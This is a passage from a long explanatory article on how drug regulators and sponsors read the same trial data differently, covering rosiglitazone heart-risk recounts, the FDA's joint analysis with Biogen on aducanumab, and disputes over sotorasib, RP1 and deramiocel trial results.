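In the 33 trials, the odds of a heart attack, heart failure or death were 1.33 times as high on rosiglitazone (interval 1.09 to 1.61). Heart failure accounted for much of this increase, with an odds ratio of 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09). For heart attacks alone, the ratio was 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51), and it fell to 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) when the researchers added trials for which they had only summaries.

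The overall percentages seem to contradict these ratios, since 2.3% of rosiglitazone patients and 2.4% of the others had one of these events. They differ because the ratios come from a meta-analysis, which compares patients within each trial before combining the trials. If a trial of fairly healthy people puts two thirds of them on rosiglitazone, it adds many patients and few events to the drug's total. This lowers the drug's overall percentage and makes it look safer than it is.

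For 29 trials, Wallach and colleagues could also compare the patient-level data with the summaries that earlier meta-analyses had used. In 26 of these, they counted more heart attacks in the patient data. (Their full breakdown adds up to 30 trials, so one of the figures must be wrong.) The number of cardiovascular deaths was the same in 23 trials, lower in the patient data in five and higher in one. Even so, the odds ratios comparing treatments were broadly similar with either source.

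Their figures for RECORD show how much a count depends on its rules:

| Who counted | Heart attacks (rosiglitazone v comparison) | Cardiovascular deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee | 64 v 56 | 60 v 71 | 136 v 157 |
| Duke | 68 v 60 | 88 v 96 | 139 v 160 |
| Wallach and colleagues | 167 v 158 | 44 v 42 | 135 v 158 |

All three counts agree closely on total deaths, but not on cardiovascular deaths or heart attacks. Wallach and colleagues worked from lists of coded adverse events and did not send each case to an adjudication committee, which probably explains why their heart attack count is so high. Duke's doctors judged 1,474 suspected heart attacks and confirmed 137, in 128 patients.

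A looser count can also make a difference between treatments look smaller. In Wallach and colleagues' figures, 7.5% of rosiglitazone patients and 7.1% of the others had a heart attack, a ratio of about 1.06, compared with 1.13 in Duke's count. The difference between the two ratios is well within the range of chance. But if many of the extra events were not heart attacks, they would have occurred about equally often in both groups and pulled the ratio towards 1.

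This study had the patient data but still had counting problems of its own. *The BMJ* later published a correction, *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2021), because the numbers of deaths in four trials differed from those in other reports. In three of these trials the differences were 28, 24 and 11 deaths, a total of 63. The original paper had counted only 60 deaths across all 33 trials, so its odds ratios for death deserve little weight.

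### Safeguards for the person who recounts

Someone who recounts a trial has to decide which files to read, what qualifies as a heart attack and what to do when a file has too little information to tell. Experienced doctors make these decisions differently. The first committee and Duke both judged the cause of the same 251 deaths and disagreed on 52 (21%). If a reviewer disagrees with the company on about one case in five, that may therefore reflect only ordinary differences of opinion.

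A reviewer who already suspects a drug needs to be blinded to which treatment each patient received, as much as the first committee did. In the RECORD trial, a reviewer who classed 15 doubtful cases of chest pain in patients on rosiglitazone as heart attacks would have turned an inconclusive result into an alarming one.

A reviewer can also introduce bias by searching one group harder than the other. Suppose a trial missed five heart attacks in each group. A reviewer who rereads only the files of patients on the new drug will find five real heart attacks, but the recount will be misleading because nobody looked for the five missed in the other group.

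Duke's procedure dealt with both problems. Its staff searched both groups in the same way, hid which treatment each patient had received, and had two doctors judge every case under definitions fixed in advance. After the results were out, the team and members of RECORD's steering committee discussed their disagreements, but neither side changed any decisions. When the team repeated the analysis using only the cases with enough information, the hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.09.

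The independent recount took almost three years from the 2010 meeting, far longer than the FDA has for an ordinary review. But a single reviewer can find out whether a full recount is worthwhile by reading a few hundred forms. A colleague could first pick the files at random from both groups and black out the drug names. If most of the errors the reviewer found favoured the sponsor's drug, the agency would have a strong reason to order a full recount.

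## Aducanumab: when the regulator worked closely with the applicant

FDA reviewers normally analyse a company's data separately from the company. For the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, they did much of this work jointly with its maker, Biogen. The agency's statisticians thought the evidence was too weak for any kind of approval, but the FDA approved the drug in 2021.

### Two identical trials, two results

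Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients in the early stages of the disease. Biogen randomly assigned each patient to a low dose, a high dose or placebo, given by infusion every four weeks for about 18 months.

The primary endpoint was the change in a dementia score. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The ratings are added to give a total from 0 to 18.

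Both trials included a futility analysis, an early check on whether they were worth continuing. Statisticians used the data up to December 2018, when about half the patients had had time to finish, to estimate each trial's chance of success if it continued. Under a rule set in advance, the trials were futile if that chance was below 20% for both doses in both trials. It was, and Biogen stopped the trials in March 2019.

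The statisticians assumed that the drug worked about equally well in both trials, so they pooled the results to predict how the remaining patients would do. Suppose one trial shows a benefit of 0.4 points at the halfway point and the other shows none. The pooled forecast is 0.2 points for the remaining patients in both, which makes the better trial look less promising than its own results suggest.

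Doctors had continued to collect blinded data until March, and in this larger dataset EMERGE succeeded at the high dose. According to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, scores worsened by 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the high dose, a difference of 0.39 points (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.69, p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did 0.03 points worse than those on placebo (confidence interval 0.26 better to 0.33 worse).

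The benefit in EMERGE was 22% of the decline on placebo, but it was less than half a point, which is the smallest step in the rating of any one area. A simple average of the two trials gives a benefit of 0.18 points, which is not statistically significant (the interval runs from 0.39 better to 0.03 worse). Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the results of two identical trials about one time in 20, but Biogen and some FDA staff looked for another explanation.

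### The working group

In June 2019, FDA staff and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), an investigation by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, describes what followed. The committees also released some of the FDA's papers as *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), including the minutes of the group's first meeting on 2 July.

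The group's first task was a "virtual completion" of the trials, using statistical models to simulate how they might have ended if Biogen had not stopped them. The minutes include a reminder to maintain scientific rigour, but also an instruction to "feel proud to be driving this endeavor forward". Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, was on a smaller team from both sides that planned to meet twice a week.

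The House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the next 12 months. At least 66 of the calls and emails had no official record. Biogen kept the minutes of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the FDA.

In September 2019, the statistical reviewer told colleagues that the data were not substantial evidence that the drug worked. From about October, after the statisticians had raised their concerns, they were no longer invited to the working group, and nobody consulted them on the final details of the models.

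There was a case for working together because Biogen knew the dataset, and both sides needed to find out whether stopping the trials early had made the results impossible to interpret. But when Biogen completed its application in July 2020, some of the FDA staff who would judge the analysis had spent a year helping to build it. Public Citizen (2020) proposed a firewall that would require different staff to review an application after this kind of collaboration. The new reviewers would need time to learn the data, but they would have no earlier work to defend.

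### The dose explanation and the statisticians' objections

Biogen's main explanation for ENGAGE's result was that too few patients had received the full dose. About two thirds of the patients in the trials carried ApoE4, a gene variant that makes brain swelling and small bleeds more likely on aducanumab. Carriers in the high-dose group at first received at most 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In March 2017, Biogen raised their target to 10, the same as for other patients. ENGAGE had enrolled more of its patients than EMERGE by then, so the change applied to fewer of them. According to *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease*, 29% of patients in EMERGE reached full dosing, compared with 22% in ENGAGE.

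Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that the ENGAGE patients who had received the most aducanumab did about as well as patients in EMERGE. But these ENGAGE patients were not chosen at random. Patients who never miss an infusion may be healthier than those who do, as with the people who kept taking the heart tablet. The analysts compared the patients who had received the most drug with similar placebo patients, but could match them only on characteristics the trial had recorded. Among patients with an intermediate number of full doses, the two trials' results still differed.

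FDA statisticians presented their objections to a council of senior agency staff in March and April 2021. The minutes in *Aduhelm Investigation* record several problems with the explanation:

- After the dose increase, the low-dose group in EMERGE did better than the high-dose group.
- Patients without ApoE4 had been on the higher dose from the start, but they generally benefited less than carriers. If the dose explained the results, they should have benefited more.
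- Placebo patients who joined EMERGE after the change seemed to decline faster than those in ENGAGE, which may have made the drug look better.
- In EMERGE, there was little or no correlation between how much amyloid a patient lost and how the patient's score changed.

The FDA's neurology reviewers replied that the placebo group in EMERGE had never declined by more than the two points Biogen assumed when planning the trial. The agency's pharmacologists said that a comparison of individual patients can miss a real relationship, and that the link between amyloid and decline was strong in group averages. An individual comparison could miss a relationship because one person's dementia score varies for many reasons. But there were few groups to compare, and the statisticians said the link depended heavily on Study 103, a small early trial that Biogen had designed mainly to test safety.

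Blinding was another concern, because brain swelling could interrupt a patient's infusions, and patients and relatives might then guess that the patient was on the drug. The clinicians who scored the patients did not know about the swelling, but they relied partly on what patients and relatives told them. The neurology reviewers found similar results in treated patients with and without swelling, which reassured some council members but not others.

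The council generally agreed that EMERGE was a positive trial. Its result was harder to interpret because ENGAGE, an identical trial, had failed. Even if a drug does nothing, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of two trials will show a significant benefit at a given dose. The dose explanation could have made ENGAGE less worrying, but it failed several of the statisticians' checks.

### The briefing document and the committee's votes

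Advisory committee members usually receive one document from the company and another from the FDA. For aducanumab, they received a joint document with sections from each. The FDA had used joint documents nine times before, always for cancer drugs, and its cancer office told internal investigators that it would hesitate to use the format if reviewers disagreed.

The statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after their colleagues and Biogen had started writing. On 9 October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had written for its own section into the company's section, and Biogen did. Committee members who read the paragraph there could not have known that the FDA had written it.

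The document presented the agency's view that the failure of ENGAGE did not cancel out the success of EMERGE. Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* reports that the statistical reviewers dissented and called for a new trial. The committee met on 6 November and voted on four questions. The vote counts are from *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

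| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, on its own, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103 provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering all the studies, can EMERGE serve as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

RAPS reported that some members objected to having to consider EMERGE separately from ENGAGE. They also referred repeatedly to Massie's review, so they knew his objections. The joint document alone would have given them a much more favourable picture.

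### Approval on a different measure

Until April 2021, the FDA considered aducanumab for ordinary approval, which requires evidence that patients benefit. After the council gave unfavourable feedback on 7 April, senior staff turned to accelerated approval. This route lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

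The FDA was now using amyloid as the surrogate endpoint. At the November meeting, Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, had told the advisory committee that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". The FDA did not return to the committee when it changed its position, and the council had not discussed the accelerated route. In its 2018 guidance on early Alzheimer's disease, the agency had written that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on such markers would predict a benefit to patients.

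FDA staff reached three different conclusions from the same trials. The clinical lead in the neuroscience office and the clinical pharmacologists favoured ordinary approval, while the heads of the drug centre and the neuroscience office favoured accelerated approval. Sylva Collins, the head of biostatistics, opposed both at a meeting in late April, according to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*. The agency approved the drug on 7 June.

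In its defence, the FDA argued that patients in EMERGE who lost more amyloid had, as a group, declined more slowly. Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* reports that FDA reviewers also cited data from two other antibodies, Eli Lilly's donanemab and BAN2401, which Biogen was developing with Eisai. Some of these data had not been available to the advisory committee. Senior officials also gave weight to patients' need for treatment. In a letter to committee members, the FDA pointed out that aducanumab was the first new Alzheimer's treatment since 2003.

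The ENGAGE trial is a problem for the amyloid argument because aducanumab lowered amyloid there too, yet patients on the high dose did no better than those on placebo. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* treats this result as an outlier among trials of the three antibodies and attributes it to lower doses and a few patients who got worse very quickly.

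Later trials of other drugs made it more plausible that removing amyloid can help, which supported the FDA's view of amyloid more than its decision on aducanumab. BAN2401, now called lecanemab, received accelerated approval in January 2023 and ordinary approval later that year, after a confirmatory trial showed a benefit. Donanemab received ordinary approval in 2024.

### The end of aducanumab

The FDA first approved the drug for "the treatment of Alzheimer's disease", although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. The House committees found that FDA staff had suggested this broad wording for the label and that Biogen had accepted it despite private doubts about the evidence. After a month of criticism, Biogen asked the FDA to narrow the label.

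Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year and estimated that sales might peak at $18 billion a year. Several large hospitals and insurers refused to provide or pay for the drug, and its revenue for 2021 was $3 million. Biogen halved the price. In April 2022, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. In 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, which could have shown whether aducanumab works and had been due to finish by August 2029.

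### What the investigators found

The FDA's internal reviewers concluded in May 2021 that the agency's contacts with Biogen before the application were appropriate, given the need for Alzheimer's treatments, but "exceeded the norm in some respects". They also found that the agency should not have used a joint briefing document while its own offices disagreed. When the House committees later published their more critical report, the FDA told Fortune (2022) that it was the agency's job to interact frequently with companies. Biogen said it stood by the integrity of its actions.

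The House committees asked the FDA to record all substantive contacts with companies and to set rules for joint briefing documents. Poor records had made its collaboration with Biogen hard to reconstruct. According to HHS OIG, the official file documented five meetings between July 2019 and July 2020, while the committees had counted at least 40.

The inspector general examined 24 drugs with accelerated approval and had concerns about three of them. The investigators had picked ten of the 24 after hearing complaints about them, so the proportion can't be generalized to all accelerated approvals. Before aducanumab, senior officials had approved at least one drug over their reviewers' objections. In 2016, the FDA approved eteplirsen, for a fatal muscle disease, after the head of the drug centre overruled a review team that thought its effect on a surrogate endpoint was too small. The agency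 later approved three similar drugs. The reviewer of one of them doubted the evidence but felt bound by the earlier approvals.

HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define when its accelerated approval council, which Congress created in 2022, must advise on an application. The FDA rejected that recommendation but accepted another, to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

### How often reviewers and advisers disagree with the decision

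Recorded disagreement within the FDA over whether to approve a drug seems to be uncommon. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) covers the published files on 174 new drugs that the agency approved from 2011 to 2015. At least one disagreement appears in 42 files (24%), but only 12 (7%) involve a dispute about approval itself. Most of the others concern warnings, further studies or the wording of the label. In 11 of the 12 disputes about approval, the FDA attached conditions, such as another study or a plan to manage risks.

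These figures probably understate disagreement because they include only recorded disputes about drugs that the FDA approved. If a statistician persuaded colleagues to reject a drug, the case would not appear.

Another study looked at 22 drugs that the FDA first rejected over doubts about their effectiveness and then approved between 2013 and 2018. *Review highlights lack of consistency in FDA's 'close call' approvals* (Schneider, 2021) reports that the FDA approved seven of them without new information from the company. The researchers found that some decisions changed when a different division took over the application. A second look can correct a mistake, but no decision memo compared its reasoning with earlier approvals, so it is hard to tell whether the FDA treated similar drugs alike.

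The FDA went against its advisory committees in three of seven cases (43%) in 2025, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* takes these figures from the investment bank Jefferies. The agency approved two drugs after negative votes and rejected one after a positive vote. Seven decisions are too few to establish a trend, since three or more departures would occur about 9% of the time even if the true rate were still 16%.

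The number of meetings may matter more. The FDA held an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024 and seven in 2025, none of them in the last months of the year. In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings on individual drugs because they were a lot of work and repeated the agency's own review. Without the meeting on aducanumab, outsiders would have learned about the statisticians' objections only after the FDA approved the drug.

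### User fees

Drug companies' fees cover more than half the cost of the FDA's drug reviews. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company usually pays a fee when it submits an application, and annual fees for drugs it already sells. In return, the FDA commits to review deadlines and formal meetings with companies.

Joel Perlmutter, one of three advisers who resigned over aducanumab, wants Congress to fund the FDA fully and end this financial link, Schneider reports. He is concerned that an agency that depends on companies for its budget may come to treat them as customers. The main counterargument is that a company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency does not lose the fee by rejecting it.

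Bias from user fees is harder to measure than bias from trial funding. Researchers can compare trials of the same drug with different funders, but the same FDA staff review applications whether or not the company had to pay a fee. A comparison of decisions before and after 1992 would also reflect every other change in drug development since then. The aducanumab investigations show that FDA staff worked unusually closely with one company, but they don't settle whether the fees cause bias, because every large company pays them and most do not get a year of joint analysis.

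The deadlines are a more direct source of pressure, and FDA reviewers were already complaining about them in 2003. Congress must renew the fee programme every five years, and the current term ends in September 2027. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate the terms with industry, so companies have a say in how long the agency takes to review their drugs.

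## Sotorasib and RP1: cancer trials the FDA read differently from their sponsors

FDA staff and Biogen analysed aducanumab's trials together and described them in a joint document. For the cancer drugs sotorasib and RP1, the agency analysed the data itself and published its objections before an advisory committee met, so outsiders could compare two interpretations of the same patients' results.

Some of the objections were about how a trial was conducted, such as far more patients leaving one treatment group than the other. Others were about what should count as success, such as whether shrinkage in an injected tumour shows that a drug works throughout the body. A reviewer with patient-level data can recalculate a result under a different definition of success, but can't fill in scans that nobody took.

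### The CodeBreaK 200 trial

Amgen's sotorasib (Lumakras) is a pill for lung cancers with a mutation called KRAS G12C. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in May 2021 because tumours had shrunk in 36% of the 124 patients in a trial without a comparison group. Amgen then had to confirm the benefit in a randomised trial, CodeBreaK 200, which it had started in 2020.

In the trial described in an FDA briefing document (2023), Amgen randomly assigned 345 patients whose cancer had grown despite earlier treatment to sotorasib, a pill, or docetaxel, an older chemotherapy given by infusion. The trial was open-label because a pill and an infusion are hard to disguise. The primary endpoint was progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows by a set amount or the patient dies. Patients had scans every six weeks for most of the first year, and radiologists who did not know which drug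 each patient received judged the scans in a central review.

| Outcome | Sotorasib (171 patients) | Docetaxel (174 patients) | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median progression-free survival | 5.6 months | 4.5 months | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.86) |
| Median overall survival | 10.6 months | 11.3 months | 1.01 (0.77 to 1.33) |
| Patients whose tumours shrank enough to count as a response | 28% | 13% | – |

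The trial met its primary endpoint, but patients on sotorasib did not live longer. They did have fewer severe side effects from treatment (33% against 40%), according to Healio's *FDA panel* (2023). The agency's own analysis of Amgen's data gave the same hazard ratio of 0.66, so the calculation was not in dispute.

One disagreement was about how to describe the benefit. Amgen emphasised the hazard ratio, which stayed between 0.60 and 0.72 in its analyses. The FDA also looked at the difference between the medians, which was about five weeks and therefore shorter than the six weeks between scans. If a cancer starts to grow in week 7, the doctors find out in week 12. The FDA's statisticians repeated the analysis on the assumption that growth could have happened at any time between two scans. The medians were then 4.47 and 4.30 months, a difference of five days, according to the agency's slides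 (Puthiamadathil, Song and Vellanki (2023), in *Sotorasib for KRAS G12C Mutated Locally Advanced or Metastatic Nonsquamous Non-Small Cell*). (The briefing document also gives a difference of five days but prints the sotorasib median as 4.2 months, which doesn't fit.)

The hazard ratio in that analysis was 0.71 and still statistically significant. A median depends on a single point on each group's curve, while the hazard ratio uses the whole curve, so the five-day figure alone doesn't show that the drug failed. But given that figure, a patient could learn little from the trial about how much extra time to expect.

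### Patients who left before treatment

Of the 174 patients assigned to docetaxel, 23 (13%) never received it, compared with two of the 171 (1%) assigned to sotorasib. The 23 came from 18 hospitals, so one careless site can't explain the gap. Amgen had been announcing promising results for sotorasib since June 2019, almost a year before the first patient joined, and docetaxel was known to shrink few tumours. Many patients had probably joined hoping to get sotorasib.

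Twenty docetaxel patients left without a single scan after joining. Statisticians "censor" such patients, meaning they stop counting them from the last date with usable information and do not record a progression. This is fair if the people who leave would have done about as well as those who stay. Suppose 20 other docetaxel patients are due for a scan and ten of them have growing cancers, a progression rate of 50%. If five of the ten without growing cancers leave just before the scan, the recorded rate becomes ten out of 15, or 67%, which makes docetaxel look worse than it is.

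Nobody knows whether the 20 patients were healthier than the rest. A slightly higher share of them had cancer in the liver, which was associated with worse results in this trial, but a lower share were current smokers, which was associated with better results. The FDA calculated that the result would lose statistical significance if their risk of progression was at least 55% lower than that of the patients who stayed. That is a large difference, so the dropouts alone are a fairly weak reason to reject the result.

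### Doctors' readings and early switching

A small difference in measurement can change whether a cancer is judged to have progressed. The usual threshold is 20% growth, so a tumour that has gone from 30 to 36 millimetres qualifies, but a second radiologist who measures it as 35 millimetres would not call it progression.

The treating doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. The FDA looked at the cases in which these doctors and the central reviewers dated a patient's progression differently. The doctors' date was earlier in 46 of 67 such cases (69%) on docetaxel and 52 of 89 (58%) on sotorasib. If the trial had relied on the doctors' dates, early calls would have shortened progression-free survival on docetaxel, and late calls would have lengthened it on sotorasib. But a simple test of the difference between 69% and 58% gives a p-value of about 0.19, so this pattern could easily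 be chance.

The doctors' readings could also affect the central result, because they influenced when patients stopped docetaxel. From early 2021, Amgen let docetaxel patients switch to sotorasib after their cancer progressed. The FDA had discussed this change with the company as a way to reduce dropouts, but 99% of the patients had enrolled before it reached their hospitals. Of the 46 patients who switched, 19 had not yet progressed according to the central reviewers. Scans taken after the switch could not show how long docetaxel would have held back these patients' cancer, so the statisticians censored these patients.

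This group does seem to have been healthier. Nine of the 19 (47%) had died by the analysis, compared with 19 of the 27 (70%) who switched after the central reviewers confirmed progression. The 19 had a 58% lower risk of death, measured from the date their doctors called progression (hazard ratio 0.42, interval 0.19 to 0.95). Both groups took sotorasib after switching, so the drug is unlikely to explain the difference. Censoring the 19 probably removed some of docetaxel's better results.

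In Amgen's defence, the protocol required an independent radiologist to confirm progression before a patient could switch, which makes it less likely that doctors invented progression to get their patients the new drug. The statistical problem remains, because this radiologist was separate from the reviewers whose readings decided the endpoint.

The FDA then combined the 19 early switchers with the 20 dropouts. The result would lose statistical significance if these 39 patients had at least a 50% lower risk of progression than the docetaxel patients who stayed. A difference of that size is plausible for the switchers, given how much longer they lived, but there is little evidence either way for the dropouts.

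### The scans Amgen asked about

The most serious objection was about an interim analysis of data up to October 2021. At first it gave a hazard ratio of 0.80 (interval 0.60 to 1.08, p = 0.08), which was not statistically significant.

Amgen noticed that the trial had censored 51 patients for starting a new cancer treatment, more than it expected. In 23 of them, the independent radiologist had confirmed progression but the central reviewers had not. Amgen raised this with the company that ran the central review, which decided that 13 of the cases needed another look. Its radiologists changed 11 (12, according to the FDA elsewhere) from no progression to progression. The hazard ratio fell to 0.70 (0.52 to 0.93, p = 0.009), and the result became statistically significant.

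All 23 patients were on docetaxel. Each changed reading turned a censored patient into one whose cancer had grown, so the changes could only help sotorasib. Reviewing only docetaxel patients is the same mistake as recounting heart attacks only among the patients who took rosiglitazone. The selection was not necessarily deliberate, since only docetaxel patients could switch drugs and be censored for it. Amgen (2023) described the review as the imaging company's effort to find the cause of the mismatches and assure the quality of the data. But the trial's rules for reading scans barred the sponsor from any input into the readings, and the FDA considered the episode a potential violation.

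Amgen asked whether it could apply for approval with the new interim result. The FDA advised against it and recommended that the radiologists re-read every patient's scans. The final hazard ratio of 0.66 comes from that complete re-reading, not the selective one. But in the selective re-reading, the same company's radiologists reached different answers from the same scans, and a dozen readings were enough to change the interim result from a failure to a success.

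### The vote and what happened to sotorasib

In October 2023, the FDA asked its cancer advisers whether they could reliably interpret the trial's progression-free survival result. They voted 10 to 2 that they could not, according to *FDA’s ODAC Votes No for Sotorasib in KRAS G12C-Mutated NSCLC* (Sava, 2023). The FDA did not ask them whether sotorasib should receive ordinary approval.

According to the agency's slides, a negative answer would mean that the trial had not verified the drug's benefit and that Amgen would still have to conduct a confirmatory trial. The FDA would not automatically withdraw the approval, because it also considers the drug's safety and whether it shortens lives. CodeBreaK 200 gave no clear sign that sotorasib shortens lives. The FDA did not revoke the accelerated approval, so patients could still get the drug while the evidence for it remained incomplete.

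Some of these problems were avoidable. The FDA had earlier recommended making overall survival a primary endpoint, and survival doesn't depend on how anyone reads a scan. In its slides, the FDA also suggested allowing patients to switch drugs, reading scans centrally in real time, and tracking the survival of patients who leave the trial early. A similar trial of a rival drug, adagrasib, let docetaxel patients switch only after central reviewers had confirmed progression.

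### RP1: 47 responders or 22

RP1 is a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumours. Its maker, Replimune, tested it with nivolumab (Opdivo), an established immune therapy given by infusion. The trial, IGNYTE, included 140 patients whose melanoma had grown despite nivolumab or a similar drug. Everyone received both treatments, so there was no comparison group.

The primary endpoint was the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank by a set amount or disappeared. Replimune counted 47 responders, 23 complete and 24 partial, while the FDA's main analysis counted 22. FDA (2026), the agency's briefing document for the advisory committee, explains the difference.

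Radiologists measure response with a set of rules called RECIST. Before treatment starts, they choose a few "target" tumours and add up their diameters. A later drop of at least 30% in the total counts as a partial response, provided the cancer hasn't grown elsewhere. The rules assume that a drug travels through the whole body, so any tumour is a fair test of it. RP1, however, is injected directly into tumours. Suppose a doctor injects both of a patient's target tumours, which measure 30 and 20 millimetres. If they shrink to 20 and 10 millimetres, the total has fallen by 40%, but this doesn't show whether RP1 would affect an uninjected tumour in the liver.

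Of Replimune's 47 responders, 23 had received injections in all their target tumours and two had no target tumours at the start. The FDA reclassified these 25 patients as non-responders, which alone lowered the response rate from 33.6% to 15.7%.

| Who counted | Patients included | Responders | Response rate (95% confidence interval) | Median duration of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replimune | 140 | 47 | 33.6% (25.8% to 42.0%) | 24.8 months |
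| FDA, main analysis | 140 | 22 | 15.7% (10.1% to 22.8%) | 14.1 months |
| FDA, without patients who had no uninjected target tumour | 89 | 22 | 24.7% (16.2% to 35.0%) | 14.1 months |

The FDA's 15.7% is harsh because it counts all 140 patients, including 51 who could not qualify as responders under the agency's rule no matter how well they did. Leaving those 51 out gives 24.7%, but the FDA pointed out that this may introduce its own bias, because the excluded patients may differ from the rest.

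They probably did differ. By Replimune's count, 25 of the 51 responded (49%), twice the rate among the other 89. RP1 may work mainly where doctors inject it, or patients whose target tumours could all be injected may have had less advanced disease. When the FDA removed the 25 responders, the median duration of response fell from 24.8 to 14.1 months, so their responses must generally have lasted longer than those of the 22 who remained. Either explanation could also account for that difference.

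The FDA had other concerns that are not part of the 15.7%. Liang (2026), in *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*, the agency's account of its decision, lists them:

- Fourteen patients continued treatment after their doctors had judged that the cancer was progressing, and some received injections in new or growing tumours. If a new tumour appears in month 10 and shrinks after an injection, a response that should have ended may seem to continue.
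- Doctors carried out 115 invasive procedures on responders' tumours, including removing some of them before a scan. A tumour that a surgeon has cut out can't grow on the next scan.
- In at least seven responders, tissue findings changed the classification of the response in ways that the RECIST rules do not normally allow.
- Thirteen responders had several scans in a row that the reviewers could not evaluate, so their cancer might have progressed in between.

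### The case for RP1

Replimune said it had assessed responses by the unmodified RECIST rules, as the FDA had requested, according to RTTNews' *Replimune Plunges as FDA Issues Second CRL for RP1 in Advanced Melanoma*. It also argued that the FDA did not ask for an uninjected target tumour in every patient until April 2026, long after the trial. The FDA replied that it had raised the problem of injected tumours at a meeting in March 2021, when it also recommended a randomised trial. But in September 2024 the FDA told Replimune that it did not object to an application based mainly on IGNYTE. It asked for evidence that both drugs were necessary and that uninjected tumours responded too.

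Replimune tried to provide this evidence with an analysis of 108 patients who had both injected and uninjected tumours. Of these, 34 (31.5%) responded when judged only by their injected tumours, and 31 (28.7%) when judged only by their uninjected ones. These similar rates are the company's best evidence that the treatment reached the rest of the body. But doctors had chosen which tumours to inject, and may have left some alone because they were already shrinking. The data also recorded only whether a tumour was ever injected, not whether the injection came before or after a given scan. And nivolumab, rather than RP1, might have caused any response in the uninjected tumours.

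A control group on nivolumab alone could have separated the effects of the two drugs. Replimune said this would have been unethical because that kind of treatment had already failed these patients, and several cancer doctors agreed. The FDA acknowledged the ethical concern. Replimune's next trial, IGNYTE-3, avoids the problem by comparing the combination with a treatment of the doctor's choice.

The company also submitted survival data. CancerNetwork (2026) reports that 47.8% of patients were alive after three years, and that patients who didn't respond lived for a median of 18.5 months, while more than half of the responders were still alive. This comparison would favour responders even if the treatment did nothing, because patients who die in the second month don't live long enough to be counted as responders. Without a control group, we can't tell from the overall survival figure how long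 the same patients would have lived on other treatments.

### Two rejections and an approval

The FDA rejected RP1 in July 2025 and again in April 2026. BioSpace reports that after the first rejection, 22 scientists who helped design the IGNYTE-3 trial asked the agency in an open letter to reconsider. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA hands another rejection to Replimune's melanoma therapy*, Replimune claimed that the first review team had considered the drug approvable and that the agency's leaders had overruled the team.

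Replimune applied a third time in June 2026, after changes in the FDA's leadership. On 30 July, the advisory committee voted 10 to 3 that the trial's results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful". The question combined two issues, so a member who thought the benefit was real but the response rate was uncertain had one vote to express both views. Hussein Tawbi, a melanoma specialist, said the trial was perhaps not perfect, but "at the end, there were tumors that shrank", including some that nobody had injected. Paul Chapman, another panel member, was unconvinced and said "I don't know what the response rate is," as BioPharma Dive reports.

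The FDA's primary clinical reviewers still recommended rejection. Two senior officials, Asha Das and Angelo de Claro, supported accelerated approval, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA files reveal lingering concerns, contrasting views behind Replimune melanoma nod*. Das and her deputy argued that even the most conservative estimate represented an advance for patients with few options. De Claro's team acknowledged problems with the trial's design, conduct and data, but said some patients were willing to accept a lot of uncertainty. The FDA approved the drug on 6 August under the name Tudriqev.

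The third application had no substantive new efficacy data that addressed the earlier objections, so the decision changed mainly because different people weighed the same evidence differently. The FDA based the approval on a response rate of 24.2% (22 of 91 patients with at least one uninjected tumour) and a median response duration of 14.1 months, and did not accept Replimune's figures. Replimune must now show in the IGNYTE-3 trial that patients live longer. The trial is to include about 400 patients and finish in September 2030, and it had enrolled about a third of them by August 2026.

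### Deramiocel: a dispute over the statistical plan

The day before the RP1 meeting, the same committee considered deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles and the heart. The evidence came from HOPE-3, a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial.

Capricor had announced that the trial succeeded. According to NeurologyLive (2026), the company reported that patients' arm function declined 54% more slowly on deramiocel (105 patients, p = 0.029) and that a measure of how well the heart pumps declined 91% more slowly (83 patients, p = 0.041). The FDA wrote in its briefing document that the trial had missed its primary endpoint and that the heart measure showed no statistically significant difference either.

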